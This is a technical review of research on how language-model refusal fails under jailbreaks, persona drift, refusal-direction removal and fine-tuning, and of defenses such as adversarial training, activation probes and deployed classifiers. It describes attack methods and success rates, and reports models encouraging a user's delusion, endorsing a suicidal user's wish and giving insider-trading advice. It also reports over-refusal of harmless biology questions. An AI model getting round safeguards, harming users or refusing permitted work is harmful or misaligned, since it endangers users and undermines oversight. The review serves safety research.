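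The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. Its content explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only 10 percent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. The model moved away from the Assistant when users pressed it to reflect on its own nature or confided emotional distress, and it stayed in the Assistant range when they asked practical questions. In one conversation, Qwen took on the persona of a broker for insider trading and gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it had returned to the Assistant range, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

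Coding may protect against persona drift less than these short conversations suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift during long coding sessions in models from many developers, mainly in their tone and how they described themselves. Some of the 23 models drifted almost at once, and one hardly drifted at all. Compacting the earlier conversation didn't reliably reverse the drift, but a single reminder largely did.

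Drift away from the Assistant persona doesn't always lead to harmful answers. Lu and colleagues created 2,750 opening turns with different roles and followed each with 440 harmful questions. The model's position on the axis after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Models near the Assistant end rarely gave harmful answers. When models were far from that end, the rate depended on the character they were playing. An angel and a demon were about equally distant from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

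Some of the worst failures occurred in conversations where a flat refusal would also have been a poor reply. In one simulated conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's growing belief that the model was conscious and dismissed the family's concern. In another, Llama missed clear signs that a user was suicidal and endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. A test that counts refusals would not detect this kind of failure or show whether it had been fixed.

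### Activation capping

Constantly steering a model toward the Assistant could damage its other abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which changes the activations only when they fall too far from the Assistant end:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $v$ is the axis scaled to length 1, and $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the position of $h$ along it. The threshold $\tau$ is the lowest position the cap allows. If $\tau$ is 4 and a token's position is 6, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If its position is 1, the minimum is −3, so the edit adds $3v$ and raises the position to 4.

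The researchers set the threshold near the Assistant's average position and applied it to every token. They had to apply it at several layers at once for it to have a useful effect, and the best settings used 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. With these settings, harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60 percent, though Anthropic's summary of the research gives the figure as roughly 50 percent. The models did about as well as before on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly raised the scores.

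After a 60 percent reduction, an attack that began with a success rate of 65 to 89 percent would still work about 26 to 35 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings using the same jailbreaks and ability tests on which they report results, which tends to make the results look better than they should. The conversations about delusion and suicide were a separate but small check. When the researchers replayed them with capping, Qwen's replies to the claims about consciousness were more cautious, and Llama's identified the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. None of the models was a reasoning model or among the most capable of its time.

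Capping shows that a model's position on the axis affects how safely it behaves. But capping, like steering toward refusal, could work whether the persona had inhibited the safe behavior or had failed to evoke it. To find out which, researchers could measure the drive and suppression of the refusal features in the same conversation with and without the cap.

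## Training experiments that make refusal harder to override

Activation capping has to be applied whenever the model runs, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave it out. Developers can instead train resistance into the weights. Experiments with such training also provide evidence about how refusal fails. If a model is trained to refuse while researchers damage it in one particular way, it should resist other attacks that cause the same damage and stay about as vulnerable to the rest.

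### Why ordinary training concentrates refusal

Chat models open most of their refusals with the same few words. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) argues that this repetition helps explain why removing a single direction can disable refusal. The study used OLMo-2 1B, a small open model.

Suppose a training example teaches the model to begin its reply with token $r$. To make $r$ more likely, training has to move the last layer's activation $h$ roughly like this:

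$$\Delta h \;\propto\; w_r - \sum_k p_k w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the vector the model uses to score token $k$ as the next token, and $p_k$ is the probability it currently gives that token. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", the activations for harmful requests on every topic move toward the same vector.

Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank of a matrix $M$ that has one row per example:

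$$\operatorname{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2}$$

The stable rank is the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries divided by the part of that sum that lies along the matrix's strongest direction. It is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and it grows as the rows spread out.

The value is easy to work out for the first words themselves. Take a matrix $E$ with one row per refusal and one column per token in the vocabulary, and put a 1 in each row under the token that opens that refusal. If token $k$ opens $c_k$ of the $N$ refusals, then

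$$\operatorname{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k}$$

If 80 refusals all begin with the same token, the stable rank is 80/80 = 1. If they use eight different first tokens ten times each, it is 80/10 = 8. If 40 of the 80 share one first token, it is 80/40 = 2, however varied the other 40 are.

The lemma covers only the training targets, so Labunets also checked how training changes the model's activations. One small training step on the first word of a refusal moved the activations toward the refusal direction, while a step on a compliant answer or on random words moved them away from it. These changes had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, close to that of the differences between harmful requests and the harmless average. But Labunets measured the finished model, so the results show what refusal training would do to it now, not what happened during its original training.

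In the most direct test, Labunets trained versions of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings. Labunets then removed the refusal direction from each version when it had just reached a 60 percent refusal rate. The removal eliminated fewer refusals in versions trained with more openings. The largest drop in the refusal rate at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16. If the test used the same 40 questions, that is a difference of seven questions.

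The attack removed only one direction, and removing several might undo the benefit. Stable rank can't be the whole explanation, because in the developers' released versions of OLMo-2 1B, removing the direction did much less damage after supervised training than after the later training stages, even though the stable ranks were similar. Labunets does not expect varied refusals to be a complete defense.

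A related approach trains models to spread a refusal over more of the reply. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) reports that models trained on these extended refusals still refused more than 90 percent of harmful requests after the refusal direction was permanently removed. The same removal lowered the original models' refusal rates by 70 to 80 percentage points. None of the extended-refusal models stayed fully coherent afterward, so refusal seems to have become entangled with their other abilities.

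### Practicing against harmful openings and worst-case shifts

Most robustness training simulates an attack and rewards the model for refusing anyway. Qi and colleagues proposed recovery training as a remedy for shallow alignment. It starts the reply with harmful text and teaches the model to stop and refuse.

Other methods disturb the numbers inside the model. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) shifts the vectors that represent the input words, and latent adversarial training (LAT) shifts the residual stream. In simplified form, both solve

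$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} -\log p_\theta(\text{refusal}\mid H_x+\delta)\Big]$$

For each harmful request $x$ with activations $H_x$, an inner search finds the shift $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that makes refusal least likely. The outer step then changes the parameters $\theta$ to make refusal likely despite that shift. Because of the search, each update takes about 11 forward and 11 backward passes through the model, compared with one of each in ordinary training.

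Circuit breaker training scrambles the internal states that lead to a harmful answer, rather than teaching the model to refuse. This may stop the answer even after the model has begun to comply.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several of these methods on Llama 3 8B in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. They also tested their own method, DeepRefusal, which combines recovery training with removal of the refusal direction. The table shows attack success rates.

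| Training | Optimized suffix | Request disguised as code | Prefill | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 24.0% | 87.1% | 86.8% | 92.5% |
| Plain refusals | 62.0% | 58.8% | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Recovery | 50.0% | 46.7% | 3.0% | 77.7% |
| LAT | 2.0% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 91.0% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.0% | 45.7% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Direction removal only | 50.0% | 5.2% | 83.7% | 0.0% |
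| DeepRefusal | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Recovery training nearly eliminated successful prefills but did little against removal of the refusal direction. Training only with the direction removed had the opposite effect. This suggests the two attacks exploit different weaknesses, which agrees with Kwon's finding that prefills work mainly through text continuation.

The second half of that pattern has more support than the first. When Coalson and Hong later tested recovery training on the same model, removing the refusal direction brought the attack success rate to only 2 percent, compared with the 77.7 percent found earlier. Their version of the model may have been more cautious in general, since it answered only 26 percent of a set of harmless requests that look dangerous.

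The 1.2 percent attack success rate in the circuit-breaker row is for a refusal direction computed from the defended model. When Xie and colleagues used the direction from the original Llama 3 8B instead, the attack succeeded 48 percent of the time. They also report that circuit breakers cut the model's score on school mathematics from 75.4 to 42.8 percent. But their table lists exactly the same mathematics and general knowledge scores for circuit breakers on Mistral 7B, so the Llama figures are probably a copying error.

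Results for LAT vary even more between studies. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) reports that LAT concentrated refusal in Llama 2 7B, although the researchers had expected the random-looking shifts to spread it over more directions. The strongest component accounted for 54 percent of the variation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 49 percent in the ordinary chat model and 44 percent after adversarial training on the input embeddings. After the researchers removed each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model refused 17 percent of the time, the ordinary chat model 20 percent and the embedding-trained model 38 percent.

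Labunets's account predicts that order, since a larger share for the strongest component means a lower stable rank. But the comparison covers only three models, and the difference between 17 and 20 percent is within the margin of error. The advantage of embedding training is clearer.

Three studies removed the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B after LAT and found attack success rates of 45, 51.5 and 91 percent. With differences this large, ranking methods by comparing numbers from different papers is unreliable.

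### Training without the refusal direction

Another method takes less compute because it always removes the refusal direction instead of searching for the worst shift. Yu, Do and colleagues (2024) introduced this method, ReFAT, in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, after studying how four attacks changed the activations of three models. When an attack succeeded, the average change pointed roughly opposite to the refusal direction. Restoring activity along that direction to its normal level for harmful requests made the attacks largely ineffective.

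That restoration is better evidence about the cause than adding an arbitrary push toward refusal would be. In the invented example with refusal and compliance drives, returning the refusal drive to its normal 3 would not bring refusal back against a compliance drive of 4. If a normal signal is enough to bring refusal back, the attack probably did not work just by strengthening compliance. But the researchers restored the signal as a fixed value across the model's layers, which may be a stronger push than in an ordinary refusal. The result also doesn't show whether the attack inhibited the signal or hid the harm that normally triggers it.

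Yu and colleagues also describe removing the direction as close to the worst possible disturbance. Their evidence is that the refusal directions from late layers reduced the preference for refusal more than nearly all of 99 random directions did. This test is easy to pass because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions rarely affect any one behavior much.

During ReFAT training, the researchers remove the refusal direction on some harmful requests and train the model to refuse anyway. They recompute the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions, because training keeps changing it. On harmless requests, they leave the direction in place and train the model to answer helpfully. Each update takes about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass.

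The comparison with ordinary refusal training is informative because both used the same examples and differed only in the removal. For Llama 3 8B, the attack success rates were:

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffix | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% |
| PAIR | 29.9% | 29.1% | 11.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |

ReFAT's training data included no adversarial suffixes or PAIR rewrites, but the training cut the success rates of both attacks by more than half. The trained model also refused slightly fewer harmless requests that look dangerous, so general caution doesn't explain the improvement. This is good evidence that both attacks depend partly on weakening the refusal direction.

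Some optimized suffixes still worked against ReFAT, often by moving the model into another language or a very informal style. Yu and colleagues suggest that their plain English instructions produced a direction that doesn't cover such contexts. Independent results are also mixed. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they couldn't reliably reproduce its results. Xie and colleagues tested a variant of DeepRefusal that recomputed the direction during training, as ReFAT does, and it still failed 75.8 percent of the time when they removed the direction.

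DeepRefusal computes the direction once, before training. It then selects layers at random and removes the direction at random tokens within them, while some of the training replies begin with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text. The probability $p$ of selecting a layer, and of selecting a token within it, controls how severe the damage is:

| $p$ | Optimized suffix succeeds | Code disguise succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
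|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 46.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.0% | 28.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 49.5% |

As the damage increased from 0 to 0.3, the code attack almost stopped working while over-refusal rose by only 3.5 points, so a general reluctance to answer can't account for most of the gain in protection. Above 0.5, more damage added almost no protection and over-refusal rose steeply.

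The benefits did not carry over to every model. The code attack still succeeded 73.5 percent of the time against Mistral 7B with DeepRefusal, and removing the refusal direction still worked 36.9 percent of the time against Llama 2 7B.

Xie and colleagues interpret the drop in the refusal signal during jailbreaks as active inhibition, but the signal would also drop if the model failed to recognize the harm. Their training would help in either case, because it prepares the model for a missing signal.

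### Reasoning about a written policy

OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a reasoning model on a written safety policy and teaches it to consider the relevant rules before answering. The decision to refuse can then depend on the model's chain of thought as well as on a signal present when the reply begins.

The earlier results for GPT-OSS-20B fit this idea, since researchers who removed a single direction struggled to reverse its refusals without damaging its output. But the model also differs from the older chat models in size and design, so the policy training may not explain this. A longer decision process also gives an attacker more text to influence.

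### Fail-closed alignment

ReFAT and DeepRefusal train a model to keep refusing when one refusal direction at a time is removed. The model could learn to do this by forming a second direction and relying on it just as heavily. Coalson and Hong designed fail-closed alignment to prevent this.

The researchers started from a weakness that six quite different attacks all seemed to exploit. The attacks included optimized text, PAIR's rewrites, collections of human-written jailbreaks, persuasive rewording and scrambled word order. Each one made the model's activations line up less closely with the refusal direction than on the plain requests. The researchers measured this with cosine similarity, which divides the activity along the direction by the length of the whole activation vector. A long attack prompt that adds unrelated activity could therefore lower the score without weakening refusal.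 That may be one reason Chua and colleagues, using a different measure, found that PAIR left the refusal signal active.

The training repeats four steps, ten times in all:

1. Find a direction whose removal makes the current model comply with harmful requests. The search uses the optimizer from Wollschläger and colleagues.
2. Add it to the list of all the directions found so far.
3. Remove everything on the list from the activations, at every layer and token, whenever the model reads a harmful request.
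4. Train the model to refuse under those conditions, while keeping its predictions on harmless requests close to those of the original model.

If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first $k$ directions, the removal is

$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$$

Suppose a harmful request produces the activation $(3, 4, 2)$, and the first direction found is the first coordinate. Removing it leaves $(0, 4, 2)$, so the model has to learn to use the other two coordinates to refuse. If the second search finds the second coordinate, removing both leaves $(0, 0, 2)$, and the model has to use the third. Removing only the newest direction would leave $(3, 0, 2)$, and the model could rely on the first coordinate again.

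Coalson and Hong used 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, 200 of which looked dangerous. The original model wrote its own training replies to nearly all of them. Training Gemma 2 2B on another model's replies instead gave weaker protection and more over-refusal, perhaps because part of the training taught it the other model's style.

### Testing for redundancy

The researchers then checked whether the finished Llama 3 8B had several working refusal directions. Adding any one of five directions to harmless requests lowered compliance below 80 percent, and three of those lowered it below 10 percent. Removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate only from 0 to 1 percent. In a comparison model trained with only the newest direction removed each time, removing all ten raised the rate to 97 percent.

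The contrast is large, but the last round of fail-closed training teaches the model to refuse with all ten directions missing, which is almost exactly the test. The comparison model had no such training. The 1 percent figure shows that the training worked on new requests, but it is weaker evidence about how the model handles damage it wasn't trained on.

The model still refused without the ten directions, so they don't explain its remaining refusals. Five of the ten were hardly active on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds produced mechanisms that a single direction can't capture.

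Removing a direction found by a separate search better tests how the models handle damage they did not see in training. This attack succeeded at most 1.5 percent of the time in three of the four models. In Llama 3 8B it succeeded 17 percent of the time, down from 93 percent before training but much more often than when the researchers removed all ten directions used in training. Removing a single direction can therefore still partly disable refusal in that model.

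Jailbreaks weakened all five active directions in Llama 3 8B. PAIR and an attack that evolves persona-style text lowered the first two by 53 to 58 percent and the other three by 25 to 45 percent. Enough of the signal usually remained for the model to refuse.

Coalson and Hong's training adds redundancy, but it does not make refusal a default in the circuit. The five directions were two to three times as active on harmful requests as on harmless ones, so detected harm still seems to trigger them. An attack that hides the harm completely could leave all five without input at once.

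### Comparing fail-closed alignment with other training

Coalson and Hong tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B against the six attacks. The table gives averages over the five models. The last column is the share of harmless but dangerous-looking requests that the models answered.

| Training | Attack success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 28.4% | 92.4% |
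| Recovery | 11.1% | 58.8% |
| CAT | 4.5% | 46.4% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% |
| LAT | 2.1% | 61.2% |
| Fail-closed | 1.6% | 79.6% |

The advantage in attack success over LAT was only 0.44 percentage points and not statistically significant ($p = 0.051$), and LAT had the lower average on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B. Recovery training averaged 11.1 percent mostly because it had little effect on Gemma 2 9B. Without that model, its average is 4.0 percent.

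The researchers' significance test resampled the harmful requests but kept the same models and attacks, so it can't show whether the ranking would hold for other models or attacks. On a sixth model, Granite 4.1 8B, DeepRefusal did slightly better against attacks, at 0.7 percent compared with 1.9 percent.

Fail-closed alignment compares more favorably with DeepRefusal on over-refusal. Granite answered every harmless but dangerous-looking request after fail-closed training, and 38 percent of them after DeepRefusal training. Fail-closed training still increased over-refusal in four of the five main models. Llama 2 7B went from answering 72 percent of these requests to 46 percent, and Gemma 2 9B went from 100 percent to 76 percent. Each model was tested on 50 requests, so a single request changes the result by 2 percentage points. The requests also came from the same collection as some of the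 training examples, so over-refusal on other topics could be worse.

Scrambling the word order of requests still worked 21.5 percent of the time on Gemma 2 9B with fail-closed training, while LAT and DeepRefusal stopped this attack completely. Coalson and Hong examined the attack in the version of Gemma 2 9B that had received recovery training, where it succeeded 82 percent of the time and lowered activity along the refusal direction by 96 percent. Restoring that direction brought the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80 percent. The loss of the refusal signal therefore explains the failure in that version, though scrambled words could cause the loss by making the harm harder to recognize.

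Fail-closed training lowered the success rate of prefill attacks from 49.6 to 21.7 percent, averaged over the five models and several prefill lengths. Three models stayed at or below 5.5 percent, but Llama 3 8B complied 83.5 to 87.5 percent of the time, even though it had kept refusing without any of its ten refusal directions. As in the experiments by Xie and colleagues, practice at refusing without a refusal direction gave this model almost no protection once the reply had begun to comply.

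### Attackers who adapt

A defense may do well against existing attacks and still fail against one designed for it. Coalson and Hong reran three of their six attacks, including the optimized suffix and PAIR, against each defended model so the attacks could adjust to the new weights. But they used the standard settings and didn't design an attack around the defense.

Repeated attempts alone recovered some of the success that attackers had lost to the training. In one test, the attack tried up to 7,200 versions of each request, with small random changes to spelling and capitalization, and counted as successful if any version worked. It succeeded on 14 percent of requests against the fail-closed Llama 2 7B and 12 percent against the fail-closed Gemma 2 2B, down from 98 and 82 percent before training. A low success rate per attempt can therefore understate the risk from someone who can keep trying.

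*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tuned strong attacks against 12 published defenses of several kinds and bypassed most of them more than 90 percent of the time, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The study predates fail-closed alignment, so it didn't test that method. Even so, its results mean that the 1.6 percent success rate of standard attacks is weak evidence about skilled attackers, who would probably succeed more often.

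People with access to the weights can also recalculate the refusal direction after the defense. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, argue that ReFAT, DeepRefusal and similar methods leave harmful and harmless requests easy to tell apart, so an attacker can always compute a new direction from different prompts, another layer or another token. INSEP tries to remove the difference that the calculation depends on. For the activity $p$ of each request along the difference-in-means direction, it lowers

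$$d = \frac{(\bar p_{\text{harmful}} - \bar p_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\operatorname{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \operatorname{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})}$$

If the two averages are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, $d$ is 16/2 = 8. If training moves the averages to 3.2 and 2.8, $d$ falls to 0.08, and removing the direction removes almost none of the difference between the two kinds of request. Other parts of the training objective preserve the model's refusals and its normal answers, so refusal has to depend on something other than that direction.

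Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defenses on eight models, using four attacks that edit the weights and one prefill attack. INSEP had the best average on a combined score for safety and quality. They included quality because a harm classifier also counts gibberish and evasive replies as safe, so a damaged model can look well defended. This concern applies to many of the attack success rates above, especially those for circuit breakers, which are designed to make the model produce nonsense.

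INSEP may also have a cost for monitoring. A probe that reads harmfulness along the same direction would lose the signal it depends on.

### Fine-tuning after release

Anyone who has an open-weight model can remove a direction from it or train it further. Further training has been the hardest attack to resist.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine tampering attacks, most of which involved fine-tuning. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B with added defenses, including ReFAT, circuit breakers and LAT. For each combination of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by more than 10 percent. They rated each reply to a harmful request from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly it answered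 the request.

Every model, including all five with added defenses, scored above 0.74 under whichever of the nine attacks worked best against it. A defense might still have slowed some of the attacks, but someone who wants a harmful model needs only one that works. The limit on lost ability also means the altered models were still largely capable.

Studies disagree about which defenses help. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) names only two published methods with public models that offer some resistance to harmful fine-tuning, RepNoise and TAR. TAR trains the model to withstand simulated tampering. But *Deep Ignorance* (2025) cites earlier tests in which TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. It also cites other earlier tests in which circuit breakers resisted tampering best.

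Part of the disagreement comes from who runs the tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found developers often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, while the best result in other researchers' tests is several hundred steps.

Coalson and Hong report no fine-tuning test, and the DeepRefusal and INSEP papers leave fine-tuning attacks out of scope. There is little reason to expect redundancy to be enough against such attacks. Several refusal directions can compensate for one another while the weights stay fixed, but further training can change the weights that produce all of them.

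## Detectors and classifiers that do not rely on the model refusing

Fail-closed training gives a model several refusal directions, but the same detected harm triggers all of them. Developers can also add a check that doesn't depend on the model refusing. In the prefill experiments, a probe could still detect harm from the activations of a model that was about to comply, which suggests that a detector using those activations could block the reply whatever the model writes. A classifier outside the model checks the text of the conversation and doesn't use the model's refusal circuit.

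Like activation capping, either check has to run alongside the model, so it is no protection for downloaded weights.

### Following the refusal signal through the prompt

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, looked for the tokens and layers where refusal begins. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones that had nearly the same wording, copied activations from the harmful request into the harmless one, and recorded where this made the model refuse. Across 40 pairs, the effect was strongest at the harmful word and, in the middle layers, just after it. In Llama 3.2 3B, copying activations from just after the harmful word caused refusal at a peak rate of more than 60 percent, compared with about 30 percent for the last token.

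The SALO detector reads a block of activations covering every token of the prompt in about 11 middle layers. Small filters slide over this block, each spanning three layers and two, three or five tokens. SALO keeps each filter's strongest response anywhere in the prompt and combines these into one score. When the researchers averaged the responses instead, detection of one attack in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 100 percent to zero, because a signal on a few tokens disappears in the average of a long prompt.

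Hu and colleagues trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts after removing those marked as jailbreaks. They set its threshold so that it flagged 10 percent of the harmless requests in XSTest, a test set in which many harmless requests look dangerous. These are the detection rates at that threshold in Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

| Input | SALO | Simple probe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 98.3–99.0% | 93.4–99.0% |
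| Prefill | 98.8–99.4% | 68.1–96.5% |
| Optimized suffix | 85.4–96.5% | 64.2–82.9% |
| AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak text | 98.8–100% | 32.0–99.2% |

Much of SALO's success against prefills and suffixes was to be expected once it could recognize plain harmful requests, because both come after the request. AutoDAN is a harder test, but the comparison has no harmless prompts written in the same style, so a detector that flagged every long, elaborate prompt would do equally well. One of the study's baselines, which averaged activations over all tokens, caught every attack in Qwen and Llama but only 26 to 32 percent of plain harmful requests, and it did no better than chance on XSTest. SALO ranked a random harmful XSTest request above a random harmless one 93 to 95 percent of the time, so it does detect something related to harm.

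A false-positive rate of 10 percent would be too high for most services. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, SALO would flag about 100 harmless requests for each harmful one. Hu and colleagues expect far fewer false positives on everyday requests, which are less ambiguous than those in XSTest, but they did not test this.

They also optimized suffixes against both Qwen2.5 7B and the SALO detector. Detection fell from 98.6 to 84.3 percent, but only one of 70 requests produced a harmful reply that SALO missed. That request was for a review of a product the writer had never used. The model hardly treated it as harmful, so SALO had little to detect. Many of the suffixes that lowered SALO's score also garbled the request. The search ran for only 50 steps, so a longer one might do better.

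### A defense that needed two signals

An earlier detector, JBShield, flagged a prompt only if the model's activations contained both a signal of harm and a signal typical of jailbreaks. Its developers had reported that no attacks succeeded in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) tailored an attack to the detector that succeeded 46.2 percent of the time on average across five configurations of Llama 3 8B, and up to 30.7 percent of the time when JBShield's mitigation component was added. The design is fail-open because a prompt missing either signal gets through.

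Derya and Sunar propose a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which looks for inconsistency. It measures how closely the activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, which gives 15 numbers. It then calculates how unusual the combination is:

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

$z$ holds the 15 numbers, $\mu$ is their average on ordinary prompts, and $\Sigma$ describes how they vary together. Suppose there were only two numbers, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. A prompt at $(1, 1)$ would have a distance of about 1.0. A prompt at $(1, -1)$ would have a distance of about 4.5, even though each number is ordinary by itself, because two numbers this strongly correlated rarely differ by that much.

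RTV needs only ordinary harmful and harmless prompts for calibration. It scored prompts from the attack that had defeated JBShield as more suspicious than ordinary prompts 99 percent of the time. The best attack designed against RTV succeeded 7 percent of the time and took 13 times as much computation.

These results are promising for optimized suffixes, the only kind of attack that Derya and Sunar studied. They are weak evidence about unfamiliar attacks, since a persona or a translation might not produce the same inconsistency. If the model never recognizes a request as harmful, the request's 15 numbers may look like those of any harmless prompt. The 99 percent figure also isn't a false-positive rate, which depends on the threshold an operator sets.

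### Classifiers in deployed systems

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. The developers trained both on synthetic examples generated from a constitution, a written set of rules about harmful and permitted content. Even if the prompt classifier misses a many-shot attack or an optimized suffix, the reply classifier can stop the attack by detecting the harmful reply.

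However, neither classifier read the whole exchange, so the pair could miss harm that was clear only from the prompt and reply together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with a single classifier that reads the reply in context. To reduce computation, it added a first stage that screens all traffic and passes on only suspicious exchanges.

In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed those activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

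The probe has to judge a reply while the model is still writing it, but each training label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may open with harmless text, and ordinary training would push the probe to flag that text too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position $t$ by how harmful it seemed:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

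If the averaged score $\bar z$ is −3 at one position and 3 at another, the first gets 0.2 percent of the weight and the second 99.8 percent. The probe can then score the harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, tried to get it to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

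| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. Assuming the attempts were independent, testers would have had about a 48 percent chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts even if the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the one before it, and about a 12 percent chance if it were as vulnerable as the oldest system. It is still encouraging that no jailbreak got answers to all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours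 of attacks.

A similar caution applies to the refusal rate. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent reported for the original 2025 system, but their own version of that older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 percent.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable

Anthropic used the same two-stage design for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) explains that a probe screens all traffic for harmful cybersecurity uses and a classifier reviews what the probe flags. When the safeguards trigger in Anthropic's apps, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release, answers instead. Requests from developers who connect to the model directly are blocked unless the developers set up a fallback.

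The published robustness tests cover the cybersecurity safeguards, not the biology ones. In one test, an automated attacker that was blocked could retry or return to an earlier point. It completed 5 percent of its tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 73 percent with Opus 4.7 under their default safeguards. In a public competition, about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, and none that worked on most or all tasks.

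Participants in the competition couldn't automate their attacks through direct access to the model or go back after a block, so the result is weaker evidence about better-equipped attackers. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to complete several steps of a malicious task, but not to finish a long one reliably. Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts.

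### Harmless biology questions

A classifier outside the model can also block requests that the model would have answered. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* put 120 academic multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects:

| Subject | Blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
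| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked biology questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. With samples this small, 15 blocks out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of around 80 percent, but the difference between subjects is too large to be chance.

The blocks are unlikely to come from Fable's own tendency to refuse. In Anthropic's tests, the underlying model without the deployed safeguards declined only 0.03 percent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The academic questions also asked for a single-letter answer. That instruction suppressed most of Llama's refusals in the experiments by Epifantsev and colleagues, but it did not stop Fable's classifier from blocking the questions.

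According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company chose to launch the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless and low-risk requests it blocks as a precaution. A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also produces more false positives.

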